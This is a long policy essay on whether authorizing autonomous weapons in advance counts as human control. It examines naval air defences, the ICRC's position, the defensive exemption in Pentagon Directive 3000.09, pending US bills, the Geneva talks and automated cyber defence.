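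The public learns of near misses mostly by luck. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake. A technical fault in the ship's radar, rather than anyone's judgement, saved the drone by causing the interceptors to miss. If the crew had held fire, the public would probably never have heard of the incident.

Errors of hesitation go unreported in a similar way. If a crew fails to fire at a missile that then falls into the sea, nobody dies and there may be no public investigation. Air Force Times cites a chart in the Gettysburg investigation showing more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces since October 2023. The public knows that a ship mistakenly shot down one crewed aircraft in that campaign, but not how many friendly tracks crews considered engaging or how often someone decided against it.

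Navies could test both claims by publishing how often operators refused a shot that a system proposed, and what share of those refusals proved correct. These counts would be better evidence than nine disasters. Aegis recorded the Vincennes's tracks well enough for investigators to prove that the airliner was climbing, and the same kind of recording could show each refusal.

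## Whether authorization given in advance counts as human control

The argument that human control is impossible depends on the premise that control requires a human to judge each engagement. When there is time, a navy can require consent or give its officers a usable veto. But a tank crew can't judge a grenade fired from 100 metres away, and an officer can't judge each of a dozen supersonic missiles that arrive together. If people control those engagements, they do so through decisions made before the targets appeared.

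### The case for deciding beforehand

In their Small Wars Journal essay on H.R. 9729, Eric Wesley, a retired American general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, describe a commander who authorizes an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour in a defined area. The commander sets the boundaries, the features a target must have, the confidence level the software must reach before firing, and the procedures for aborting. The system records everything it does. Wesley and Poynton ask whether somebody must still click "approve" in the final second.

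The case for answering no goes roughly as follows.

1. The commander knows what class of objects the system will attack.
2. The commander limits where and for how long it can attack them.
3. The commander can end the operation.
4. The commander answers for the result.
5. The law of war places its duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and this commander has done both.
6. So the engagements are under human control, although nobody judged the individual targets.

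The legal step has some support in the treaties. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It also defines attacks as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", which would include shooting down a missile. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) quotes both passages.

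Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, reach a compatible standard by looking at how armed forces already use weapons. They require that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they know enough about the target, weapon and context to act lawfully, and that the weapon is designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it. A captain who switches on an automatic mode could meet all three requirements. In their view, a fighter pilot who has seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers, still has control. This example shows that control doesn't require seeing the target or deliberating for long, but it supports advance authorization less strongly, because the pilot chooses one particular aircraft.

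Horowitz and Scharre also describe a disagreement that the legal step can't resolve. Some people treat human control as a way to ensure that armed forces obey existing law, while others treat it as a separate requirement, which a weapon could fail even if all its attacks were lawful. Someone who holds the second view can accept everything the treaties say about planners and still deny that the commander controls each engagement.

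Answering for the result doesn't settle the matter either. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite without having controlled the dog.

Wesley and Poynton also criticize the alternative, because the person who clicks "approve" may have been awake for 18 hours and have only seconds to confirm work that nobody could check in that time. They cite a retired general, John Murray, who recalled that a soldier could qualify as a tank gunner after identifying 80% of the vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms scored about 98.8% on recognition tasks. These are good reasons to doubt the value of a hurried click, but they don't show that the earlier decision was sound. Accuracy also isn't the same as control, since a commander has more control over a less accurate gunner who obeys a cease-fire than over a more accurate machine that nobody can stop.

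Even Wesley and Poynton don't think advance authorization is always enough. They would ban autonomous nuclear launch and any system whose actions people can't predict, audit or reconstruct. They also want the strongest requirements for direct human review where a system operates in populated areas or selects people as targets.

### The case for judging at the moment of firing

Bode and Watts based their criticism of air-defence automation on a catalogue of 28 systems, which at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons such as Phalanx, eleven are area defences such as Patriot, and six are ballistic missile defences. For each system, they recorded which functions the manufacturer had automated and how upgrades had changed them. Where they could, they added how many targets it could handle at once and how quickly it could engage a target after detecting it. They then studied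 in detail five cases in which air defences shot down civilian or friendly aircraft, including Flight 655, Flight 752 and the two Patriot losses of 2003.

They concluded that successive upgrades had reduced operators to a nominal role, in which they often have the formal right to decide but not the means to use it. They think restricting a weapon's targets and surroundings doesn't make up for this, because air defences already operate under such restrictions and still shoot down the wrong aircraft.

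The catalogue is better evidence of what the systems can do than of how crews use them. Many of the close-in weapons can respond in about six seconds, which Bode and Watts consider too short for deliberation. But that is the machine's response time, and a person may have longer, as the earlier figures for Phalanx suggest. Bode and Watts also acknowledge that rules of engagement are often secret, and crews may seldom use an automatic mode that their system has. Because the detailed cases were chosen for being failures, they can't show how often operators prevented failures.

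One of Bode and Watts's findings about Patriot supports both sides. Engineers had based its criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use around the world, rather than on the threat known to exist in Iraq. Bode and Watts argue that the crew that shot down the British Tornado needed a better chance to question the computer. But someone could also have narrowed the criteria before the war, which might have saved the jet without requiring anything of the crew in the one minute it had.

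A deeper objection is that a commander who authorizes an attack in advance can't weigh facts that aren't yet known. The ICRC notes that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor like one preparing to fire it. A civilian vehicle that carries troops to the front is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way. Ramos gives the similar example of a child crouched at the roadside, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

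This objection is much stronger for some targets than for others. A missile can't surrender or become a civilian object in flight, so the main thing an officer could learn in the last few seconds is that the target was misidentified as a missile.

These cases differ in how often a person's last-moment judgement would prevent a mistake. Let u be the chance that some fact about an engagement, unknown when the commander authorized it, would make firing wrong. Let n be the chance that a person at the console would notice that fact in time. The judgement then prevents a mistake in a share u × n of engagements. For a drone that hunts people in a town, u might be 20% and n 50%, since the attacker can usually wait and look again. The judgement would then prevent a wrongful attack in one engagement out of ten. For a ship in empty waters firing at a missile two seconds away, u and n are both close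 to zero, so the judgement would prevent almost no mistakes.

When u is large and n is close to zero, as with automatic fire at small boats that appear suddenly in a busy harbour, a person at the console would be no help, and the commander who authorized the fire was guessing. Nobody at either stage controls whether the system hits the right boats.

### The ICRC's requirement of foreseeable effects

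The ICRC takes a position between these two. It accepts that people must make the legal judgement before they activate an autonomous weapon, because afterwards the system picks its own targets. But it treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation. The user must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the system might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

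Nobody can do that for an unlimited set of strikes, so the ICRC wants strict limits that keep the number of possible outcomes small. Targets should be objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. Users should limit how long the system operates, where it operates and how many times it can fire, and should keep it away from civilians. A person should supervise it and be able to switch it off. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon should destroy or disable itself. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeats the central demand to prohibit the use of such weapons when people can't anticipate and limit their effects.

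The ICRC is stricter than the six-step argument. It holds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the law also requires people to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. It also holds that a weapon's speed does not excuse anyone from taking precautions. If another weapon would let a person intervene and so reduce the harm to civilians, the law may require the commander to use it. Because the duty to cancel or suspend covers only what is feasible, a tank crew can't be expected to cancel a shot at a grenade half a second away, but the commander can be expected to switch the protection system off when a crowd gathers round the tank.

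Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, would leave less to the commander. They want a high level of human control by default, with exceptions only for particular systems and uses that states have agreed on internationally. They consider Iron Dome and MANTIS, a German defence against incoming rounds, much less troubling than the Harpy NG, a version of the radar-hunting drone that can search for up to nine hours. The ICRC's limits would probably sort these systems the same way. The two approaches differ on who decides whether a system qualifies, and an individual government has an interest in judging its own weapons leniently.

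### An hour at sea and months beside an air route

Suppose a captain approves automatic fire at low, fast, inbound tracks for one hour, over empty sea, with no friendly aircraft due. A captain on another ship leaves the same rule active for three months beside an air route. As in the earlier example of drone raids near Gulf airports, the system wrongly treats one in 10,000 friendly or civil aircraft as hostile.

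If a single aircraft strays past the first ship, the chance of a mistaken engagement is 0.01%. If 200 aircraft a day pass the second ship, 18,000 pass in 90 days, and the chance of at least one mistaken engagement is about 83%. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes assessing human control by time, geography and discernment. The two ships discern equally well and their authorizations differ only in time and geography, yet the second ship's authorization is far more dangerous.

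The second captain could know these odds and accept them, which would be reckless but would still be a decision. Control weakens because conditions may change after the captain gives authorization. Over three months, an airline may add a lower approach, a squadron may start flying home through the ship's sector, or an update may change how the radar estimates height. Bode and Watts note the same worry about how long a system runs, and how many targets it can engage, before a person next intervenes.

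A simple model shows how quickly an authorization goes out of date. Let changes that would have altered the captain's decision occur at random, c times a day on average, and let someone review the settings every R days. The chance that nothing has changed t days after a review is e^(−ct). Averaging this over the interval between reviews gives the share of time during which the authorization is out of date:

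1 − (1 − e^(−cR))/(cR)

If such a change occurs once every 30 days on average, the authorization is out of date about 2% of the time with daily reviews, 37% with monthly reviews, and 68% with a single review after 90 days. The model assumes that reviewers notice every change, so the real figures would be higher.

### An interceptor and a sea mine

A contact mine also acts on advance authorization. A naval officer knows that it will explode against a hull, chooses where to lay it, and can answer for the result. If foreseeing the kind of target and limiting the area were enough for control, that officer would control the mine as much as a captain controls an automatic gun.

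Few people would accept that, partly because a mine can't distinguish a warship from a ferry. The ICRC mentions more selective weapons, which respond to the sound, shape or movement of a particular type of enemy submarine and are less likely to be set off by a merchant ship. But even a mine of that kind could stay active after the war had ended, when sinking the submarine would be a crime. The captain of a ship with an automatic gun, by contrast, can end the authorization by turning a switch.

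In 1907, governments agreed on rules for automatic contact mines, some of which required mines to be designed to become harmless once their users lost control of them. By the same principle, an automatic gun on an uncrewed ship becomes more like a mine if it keeps firing after its data link fails.

A commander who can end the operation may not be able to stop the first mistaken shot, but can withdraw the authorization when the reason for it no longer applies.

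### A stated rule and a learned classifier

A captain who has approved a rule about speed, height and course can work out in advance how it will apply to an aircraft. That is how the captain in the invented Aegis example could foresee the danger to a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Software that has learned to recognise missiles from thousands of recorded tracks may make fewer mistakes than such a rule. But if neither the captain nor the manufacturer can state what triggers the software, the captain can't tell pilots how to stay safe.

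Testing only partly makes up for this. If the software makes no mistakes on 3,000 friendly tracks, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 0.1%. At 200 aircraft a day, that rate would still allow about one mistake every five days. The estimate also holds only for conditions like those in the test, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

The ICRC compares using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to "blind firing", and considers machine learning especially worrying when it lets the system change after activation. In a separate appeal for regulation, the ICRC (2026) warns that "non-deterministic AI" greatly increases unpredictability. But a classifier that has stopped learning normally gives the same answer to the same data every time, and its user still can't list the data that would make the weapon fire.

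A fixed rule doesn't guarantee predictability either. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people can't predict what a system will do from its rules alone, because its surroundings also shape its behaviour, especially in a city. The Patriot crews of 2003 worked with fixed criteria that they didn't know well enough to question. Control depends more on whether the person who authorizes fire can say what will trigger it than on whether an engineer wrote the criteria or a computer learned them.

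Engineers can keep some of the benefit of a learned classifier while the captain still knows the limits on what the system can fire at. The captain's rule sets those limits, and the classifier can only withhold fire from tracks inside them. The captain can't say which of those tracks the classifier will reject, but knows that it adds no danger to an airliner at 1,800 metres. However, the classifier will sometimes reject a real missile.

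### The conditions, and when authorization lapses

These cases suggest five conditions under which advance authorization amounts to human control.

1. The engagement leaves no time for a person to judge the individual target.
2. The person who authorizes fire can state what will trigger it, including which harmless objects might.
3. The area, period and number of shots are small enough for that person to judge every engagement they allow, and little that could emerge later would change the answer.
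4. Someone can watch the system and stop it, and it stops by itself if that person loses contact.
5. A named person answers for the decision, and the system keeps a record that others can check.

When all five conditions hold, control does not require a judgement on each engagement, because a person has already weighed nearly everything that anyone could have weighed. An Aegis captain who tests a rule and activates it for the length of a missile attack in open water can meet all five. The Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 did not, because its criteria were not the crew's own and the tactical director did not know it was in automatic mode. A tank's protection system easily meets the first two conditions, but the third depends on where the infantry is standing, which may change every minute.

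Authorization lapses when any of the conditions stops being true, even if nobody has changed the settings. For example, if a radar plane detects a supersonic missile far beyond the ship's own horizon, the extra warning gives the officer time to judge the target, so the automatic rule is no longer justified. A new commander should also have to approve the rule again, because the previous one can no longer switch it off.

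Equipment faults are harder to notice. The hypothetical Aegis rule spares any aircraft that answers the identification query. If the query equipment fails, as it repeatedly did on USS Gettysburg, no aircraft appears to answer, and the rule authorizes fire on friendly jets the captain meant to spare. The system should therefore leave automatic mode when a sensor the rule relies on stops working.

Leaving automatic mode while missiles are arriving is dangerous. An authorization with a fixed expiry time could expire during an attack, so the crew needs a warning early enough to renew it. An officer who renews it every hour without checking what has changed is giving the same kind of empty approval that Wesley and Poynton object to in approval given in the final second.

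## The exemption for defensive systems in policy and treaty proposals

Governments make the same kind of decision for whole classes of weapons that an Aegis captain makes for one ship when approving an automatic rule. Several American texts exempt systems that intercept incoming attacks from limits or reviews that apply to other autonomous weapons. The case for this defensive exemption is much the same as the case for tolerating ship guns and vehicle protection. Deciding which systems it should cover is harder. A text can define "defensive" by a weapon's purpose, target or capabilities, the place it protects, or the timing of the attack, and each definition exempts different weapons.

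### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapon systems twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Each approval requires three officials, who in the 2023 edition include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some defensive systems are exempt from both reviews. The department first wrote this exemption in 2012 and revised it in 2023.

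| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Targets | "targets, with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "materiel targets" |
| Purpose and timing | "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same words |
| Fixed sites | "Static defense of manned installations" | "Static defense of installations with personnel", including "networked defense" from elsewhere |
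| Crewed platforms | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | "Onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel" |
| Uncrewed vehicles | No exemption | Exempt under a separate clause |

The new wording on targets changes little. Both versions seem to let an exempt system fire at a crewed jet or boat, because the system selects the craft, not the person inside it. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a repost of a Pentagon news article, quotes an official who called the whole update "a clarification, not a major change". The two additions are hard to reconcile with that description.

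The exemption now covers networked defence. Under the directive's 2012 wording, a weapon that defended a ship had to be on board to qualify. Since 2023 it can be somewhere else and receive its tracks over a network. This can give an officer more time to judge the target. A missile flying at 290 metres per second takes 34 seconds to cover 10 km, so a battery that far in front of a base can gain about half a minute. But the people under attack may no longer be able to switch the weapon off, and the battery's crew may be relying on a distant radar that they cannot check. The clause still refers to "local defense", but the directive does not define "local", so it is unclear how far away the weapon can be.

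The other addition exempts systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations. These systems must still be supervised by an operator and aimed at materiel targets, but the new clause omits "local defense", "intercept" and "time-critical or saturation attacks", as does the matching step in the directive's flow chart. Read literally, the clause lets the Pentagon skip senior review for a weapon that protects a drone boat by striking distant targets that have not yet attacked it, even when there is ample time to decide. A Pentagon lawyer could reply that "defending" already implies the missing words, but then it is odd that the drafters kept them in the clause on crewed ships.

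A drone boat, like the uncrewed ship with the automatic gun, has no crew on board to save. It can still be worth defending, because losing it may leave a nearby crew without warning of an attack, but that is a weaker reason for putting a passing aircraft at risk than saving a crew on board.

The 2012 edition required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that they would not begin to select their own targets if communications failed. The corresponding clause in the 2023 edition omits this requirement, leaving only the general duty to stop or consult the operator when an engagement cannot go as intended.

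### Exempt from review, but not from human judgement

Even officers who work on these weapons have misread the directive. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human to authorize an engagement. Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022) says that Pelini was "simply wrong". No Pentagon policy contained such a requirement, and the directive expressly exempted from senior review the kind of counter-drone defence that Pelini worked on. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, wrote in War on the Rocks in May 2025 that Pentagon officials and others still often cited this nonexistent requirement.

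In the 2023 edition, the duty to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" covers all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including exempt ones. Exempt systems also need realistic testing, a legal review, trained operators and controls that the operators can understand. The Department of Defense wants officials to document that a system qualifies for the exemption, both before formal development and before fielding. Commanders may not use the system outside the terms of the exemption without the senior approval that the exemption waives. A commander who lets an exempt gun fire automatically at a lone drone, with more than a minute to spare, is arguably outside those terms, because the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack.

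An exempt system therefore does not get a second opinion from people outside the programme. The 2012 edition required the senior officials to be satisfied on 11 points over the two reviews, and the 2023 edition requires 14. These include whether the design accounts for risks to things that are not targets, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the system to correct unintended behaviour.

Patriot shows what a senior review might add. It entered service long before the directive, but a new system of the same kind would probably qualify for the exemption if "local defense" covers a system with its range. Its operators can stop an engagement, it fires at materiel targets, and it protects occupied sites from missiles that leave little time to respond. Yet the Army sent it to war in 2003 with a classification error that tests had already revealed. A senior review might have missed the error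 too, but the Army would have found it harder to ignore three officials with the power to refuse fielding than a test report.

Allen wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organization had tried to get an autonomous weapon through the senior review, and took this as proof of how demanding the review was. Developers may also not have needed the review, because the exemptions and semi-autonomous modes, in which an operator picks the target, covered what they wanted to build. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

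### The revision ordered in June 2026

The deadline for the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, set at 90 days, passed on 3 September 2026, and by early December the Pentagon had not published a new edition. The presidential memorandum that set the deadline also ordered annual reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not specifically address defensive systems, but it defines "controllability" as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. An operator who can only veto a shot would probably meet that definition, and one who can only prevent the next shot might too. If the Pentagon builds the new directive around this definition, ordinary autonomous weapons may fall under much the same rule as defensive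 ones, and the exemption would matter less.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, published in the week of the deadline, argued that building human control into weapons would do more good than defining them. But a defensive exemption needs definitions, because somebody has to decide which weapons it covers.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new edition would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and doubted that 90 days left enough time to study the risks. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system into hitting them. This danger is especially relevant to defensive systems, because they react to whatever an enemy sends towards them.

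Exempt systems still go through the ordinary process for buying weapons, but the Pentagon wants to speed that up too. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's November memo, which aims to reform the lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons. If a counter-drone system skips the senior review, those approvals are most of the scrutiny it gets before reaching the troops.

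The meaning of "autonomous" now also matters in contracts with AI companies. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Whether such a safeguard covers missile defence depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. An Aegis ship in Auto-Special is an autonomous weapon system under the directive, but its operators can stop it, so a definition limited to unsupervised weapons would exclude it. A contract could avoid this ambiguity by stating whether the customer may use the model to intercept missiles.

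### Bills before Congress

H.R. 9729, the U.S. House of Representatives bill titled *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), has a much broader exemption than the directive. Its main rule would require the Pentagon to identify the commander or operator responsible for each use of force with an autonomous or AI-enabled system. For five years, each target would also have to be verified with a second source that does not depend entirely on AI. Neither requirement would apply to "a United States missile defense system" or to other defence systems designed to "intercept, deflect, or engage missiles, munitions, or other weapons" used against the United States or its forces.

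Directive 3000.09 exempts certain defences from a review, while the bill would exempt them from its human-command rule altogether. An exempt system would not need an operator who can stop it, and the bill does not restrict the exemption to particular locations or to cases where there is little time to respond. The directive would still apply if the bill passed. But unlike the bill's rule, which would be law, the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and the president has ordered it to do so every year if necessary.

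Part of the exemption is easy to justify, because nobody has time to check a second source before a tank's protection system fires at a grenade. But the bill also exempts missile defences from the duty to identify the responsible commander. Speed does not justify this, because the armed forces can identify the commander weeks before an engagement.

The exemption's wording also covers targets other than missiles. Patriot, an American missile defence system, fires at crewed aircraft too, and on a plain reading the bill would not require anyone to identify the officer responsible for such a shot. But a counter-drone gun that protects only allied troops might not qualify for the exemption, because the drones are not attacking the United States or its forces.

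Two Senate bills are narrower. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, copies the directive's 2023 exemption almost word for word. But it still requires senior review for any system whose engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure, and the reviewers must certify that the system can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects amid heavy clutter. Exempt systems would still have to meet the bill's other requirements, including a commander who is accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", a phrase that leaves room for advance authorization.

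The HALO Act would also restore and widen the 2012 safeguard on lost communications. Even an autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could not pick new targets by itself once its link failed. This would settle the earlier case of the automatic gun on an uncrewed ship, since the gun would have to stop choosing targets when its operator ashore lost contact. But the bill's requirements mostly apply to systems that use AI, so they might not cover a Phalanx gun that follows fixed rules.

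Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, does not exempt defensive systems as such from review. It requires a review only for weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. It also provides that systems designed to intercept incoming threats are not prohibited "where human supervision remains part of the operational design". Many of its requirements apply only "when appropriate given system design", which would give the maker of an active protection system considerable room to argue that they do not apply.

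Kelly's bill would also create a central record of incidents. The armed forces would have to report cases where a system, including a defensive one, selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. The record would therefore include some of the errors that operators stop, which seldom become public now.

Parts of Kelly's bill have a better chance of passing than the rest because the Senate Armed Services Committee put them into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also write the directive's review process into law. If the committee keeps the scope of that process, the defensive exemption would become law too, and the Pentagon could no longer widen it on its own. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid lethal force "without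 incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". A ship's gun can meet that standard without an exemption.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update the directive. It also promotes automatic defence, as the subcommittee text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic" protection against small drones.

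The bills differ partly because a bill can accommodate defensive systems through either an exemption or a flexible rule. H.R. 9729 sets a fairly strict rule, requiring verification of each target, so it has to exempt missile defences. The directive and Kelly's bill set flexible rules that most defences can meet, so they have less to exempt.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have the same choice at the international talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An expert group there has worked on drafts that characterize these weapons as systems that select and engage a target without human intervention, which a Phalanx gun does in automatic mode. The group's text of December 2025 left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so a state that relied on such guns could still hope to have them excluded.

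In September 2026 the group's chair recorded that the group had not adopted proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function. This makes it harder for a government to argue that an air-defence system is out of scope only because it was built for defence. But states could still agree on a list of excluded types, or on rules that existing defences already meet.

In November 2026, governments decided to continue their work on autonomous weapons without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United Nations had hoped for a binding agreement on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, as Just Security notes. Disagreement over definitions was one of the main obstacles. For now, the status of defensive systems depends on national policy and the existing law of war.

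The ICRC's proposed limits for all autonomous weapons need no defensive exemption, because a gun that fires only at missiles over open water would already meet most of them. Stop Killer Robots also wants a broad treaty, which would cover weapons that use sensors to decide when to apply force, ban those that target people and regulate the rest. In 2012, Human Rights Watch described automatic missile and rocket defences as a step toward autonomy, although its main demand was a ban on weapons without a human in control.

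States with such defences have mostly tried to protect them in one of two ways. Britain has argued that existing highly automated weapons do not belong in the debate. The United States has preferred a flexible standard. In a 2016 statement described by Just Security, its mission to the United Nations explained that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the environment. This wording lets the United States keep Aegis without seeking an exemption, but another government can use the same vagueness to keep a weapon that searches for and attacks people in a city.

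Amoroso and Tamburrini's internationally agreed exceptions lie between the two. They would stop a government from declaring its own weapon defensive, but states would be slow to agree on them, since those that cannot settle on a definition may not settle on a list either.

### Three weapons to test the definitions

The table shows which of three systems would count as defensive under five simple definitions. The first is a ship's gun that fires automatically at a missile. The second is a counter-drone turret that protects a stadium or an embassy, with a crowd nearby. The third is a long-range missile that searches an area for rocket launchers and destroys one that is about to fire.

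| "Defensive" depends on | Ship's gun | Turret near a crowd | Missile against a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: protecting people or equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Target: a weapon already in flight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Place: close to what it protects | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| Timing: the attack has begun | Yes | Yes | Only if the launcher has already fired |
| Capability: unable to hit anything except weapons in flight | No, it can also hit boats | No, if it can also aim at people | No |

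Defining a defensive system by its purpose would exempt much of ordinary warfare, because an army can describe most attacks on enemy weapons as protecting its own troops. An officer who fires a missile at an enemy launcher may honestly want to protect a town, but a launcher has a crew, and the target may turn out to be a lorry or a decoy. Defining a defensive system by its capability would exempt too little, because almost any gun that can hit a missile can also hit something else.

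Target, place and timing separate the gun from the long-range missile much better. The directive's clause on crewed ships and installations uses all three, though loosely. A launcher is a materiel target, so mainly the words "intercept" and "local" exclude the long-range missile from the exemption. The clause on uncrewed vehicles lacks those words, so a supervised missile that selects coastal launchers by itself would need senior review if it protected a destroyer, but perhaps not if it protected a drone boat. If an officer chose the particular launcher, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and would not need the review in either case.

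H.R. 9729 is also unclear about whether its exemption covers attacks on launchers. It exempts defence systems that engage "other weapons" in use against American forces, which may include a launcher that has fired once, or a tank. If so, only the word "defense" limits the exemption, and the bill does not define it.

The turret raises a different problem. It is defensive in purpose, target, place and timing, but if it fires at a low drone and misses, it may kill people in the crowd behind the drone. That danger is the same whether the turret is defending or attacking. Of these texts, only the HALO Act deals with it directly, by sending such systems back to senior review.

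Even there, much depends on the meaning of "engagement zone," which is not in the bill's list of definitions. Phalanx's naval rounds can travel almost four times their effective range, and a circle with the longer radius has about 13 times the area. A zone that covers only the places where the gun can hit its target could therefore leave out most of the people its rounds can reach. The HALO Act's exception also covers only systems that defend crewed platforms and installations with personnel, so the same turret beside the same crowd would stay exempt if it were guarding a parked drone.

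### Exempting defences or including them

People who favour an exemption can point to the cost of delay. Suppose a review takes d months, and the system would prevent harm v in each of them. The review has a chance g of finding and fixing a fault that would otherwise do harm K over the system's life. Reviewing the system first does less harm than skipping the review when:

gK > dv

Suppose a review would take six months and have a 10% chance of fixing a fault that would kill 30 people. The review would then save three lives on average. If the system would save one life a month, the delay would lead to six deaths, so the armed forces should field the system at once. If the base seldom comes under attack and the system would save one life in ten months, the delay would lead to 0.6 deaths on average, and the review is worth doing.

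The answer depends on how urgent the threat is, which a general exemption ignores. The directive already lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon could use a waiver to protect a base under fire and still review the system later. Officials may object that each waiver takes up busy people's time, and that a colonel with troops under drone attack should not have to wait for one. That objection is fair for small turrets, but less so for a system as large and long-lived as Patriot.

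A better argument for exempting defences from a treaty is that a strict rule with a narrow exception may control more than a lenient rule for all weapons. If one rule has to cover both a tank's protection system and a drone that hunts vehicles, governments will tend to write it loosely enough to permit the tank's system, and the same loose rule will apply to the drone. An exception might also be needed to get the United States, Britain or Israel to join.

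A state could label its weapons as defensive to qualify for the exemption. An interceptor drone designed to attack other drones can often attack a truck too, and the difference may be only a software setting. Inspectors would have trouble checking that setting, and the owner could change it within hours. It is therefore a poor idea to exempt a whole system because its maker calls it defensive.

A government could avoid much of this by exempting defences only from the duties that speed makes impossible, such as approving each shot at an incoming grenade. It could still require the military to name the officer responsible, test the system near infantry, record every firing and keep crowds out of the danger area, because none of these slows the shot. The exemption could also cover particular uses of a system instead of the whole system. A Patriot crew could then let the battery fire automatically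 at a ballistic missile that leaves them a few seconds to respond, but would need an officer's consent to fire at an aircraft.

Such a rule requires more detail than diplomats usually put into a treaty. Crews would also have to know which case they were in, and the Patriot director who readied the launchers in 2003 did not. A rule that depends on the type of target works only as well as the system can recognise that type, so the senior review should test that ability first.

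## Delegation in cyber defence and electronic warfare

Computers already block network attacks and jam radars without anyone approving each step, and supporters of automatic weapons can cite this as evidence that delegation works. The strength of that evidence for weapons depends largely on how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can undo it.

### Blocking, isolation and patching

Network defenders delegate three main kinds of action. Blocking stops hostile traffic or files at the edge of the network, as when a mail filter rejects an attachment that matches known malware. Isolation cuts off a computer inside the network, so that an intruder who has taken over one laptop cannot reach the others. Patching repairs the faulty code that lets attackers in.

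Administrators authorize automatic blocking and isolation in advance by deciding which signs of an attack will trigger them. Patching requires consent more often. The essay in The Cipher Brief describes AI tools that find a flaw, write a fix and send it to a person for review before anyone installs it.

The essay argues that defenders no longer always have time for that review. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that measures the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. The average fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025, and a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to an hour before the end of 2026 and to a minute by 2028.

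### The DARPA challenges

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has run two competitions in which people could not help their machines once the final began. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, the machines attacked one another's programs while defending their own. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), they found, exploited and patched flaws in seconds. Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won. The programs under attack were custom-made and ran on a special operating system (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*), so a bad patch could not disrupt anyone's real work.

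The AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) used real open-source software and gave the teams access to large language models. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43, which is 68% of the total and 80% of those found. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37%. They also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. On average, a patch took 45 minutes and a competition task cost about $152.

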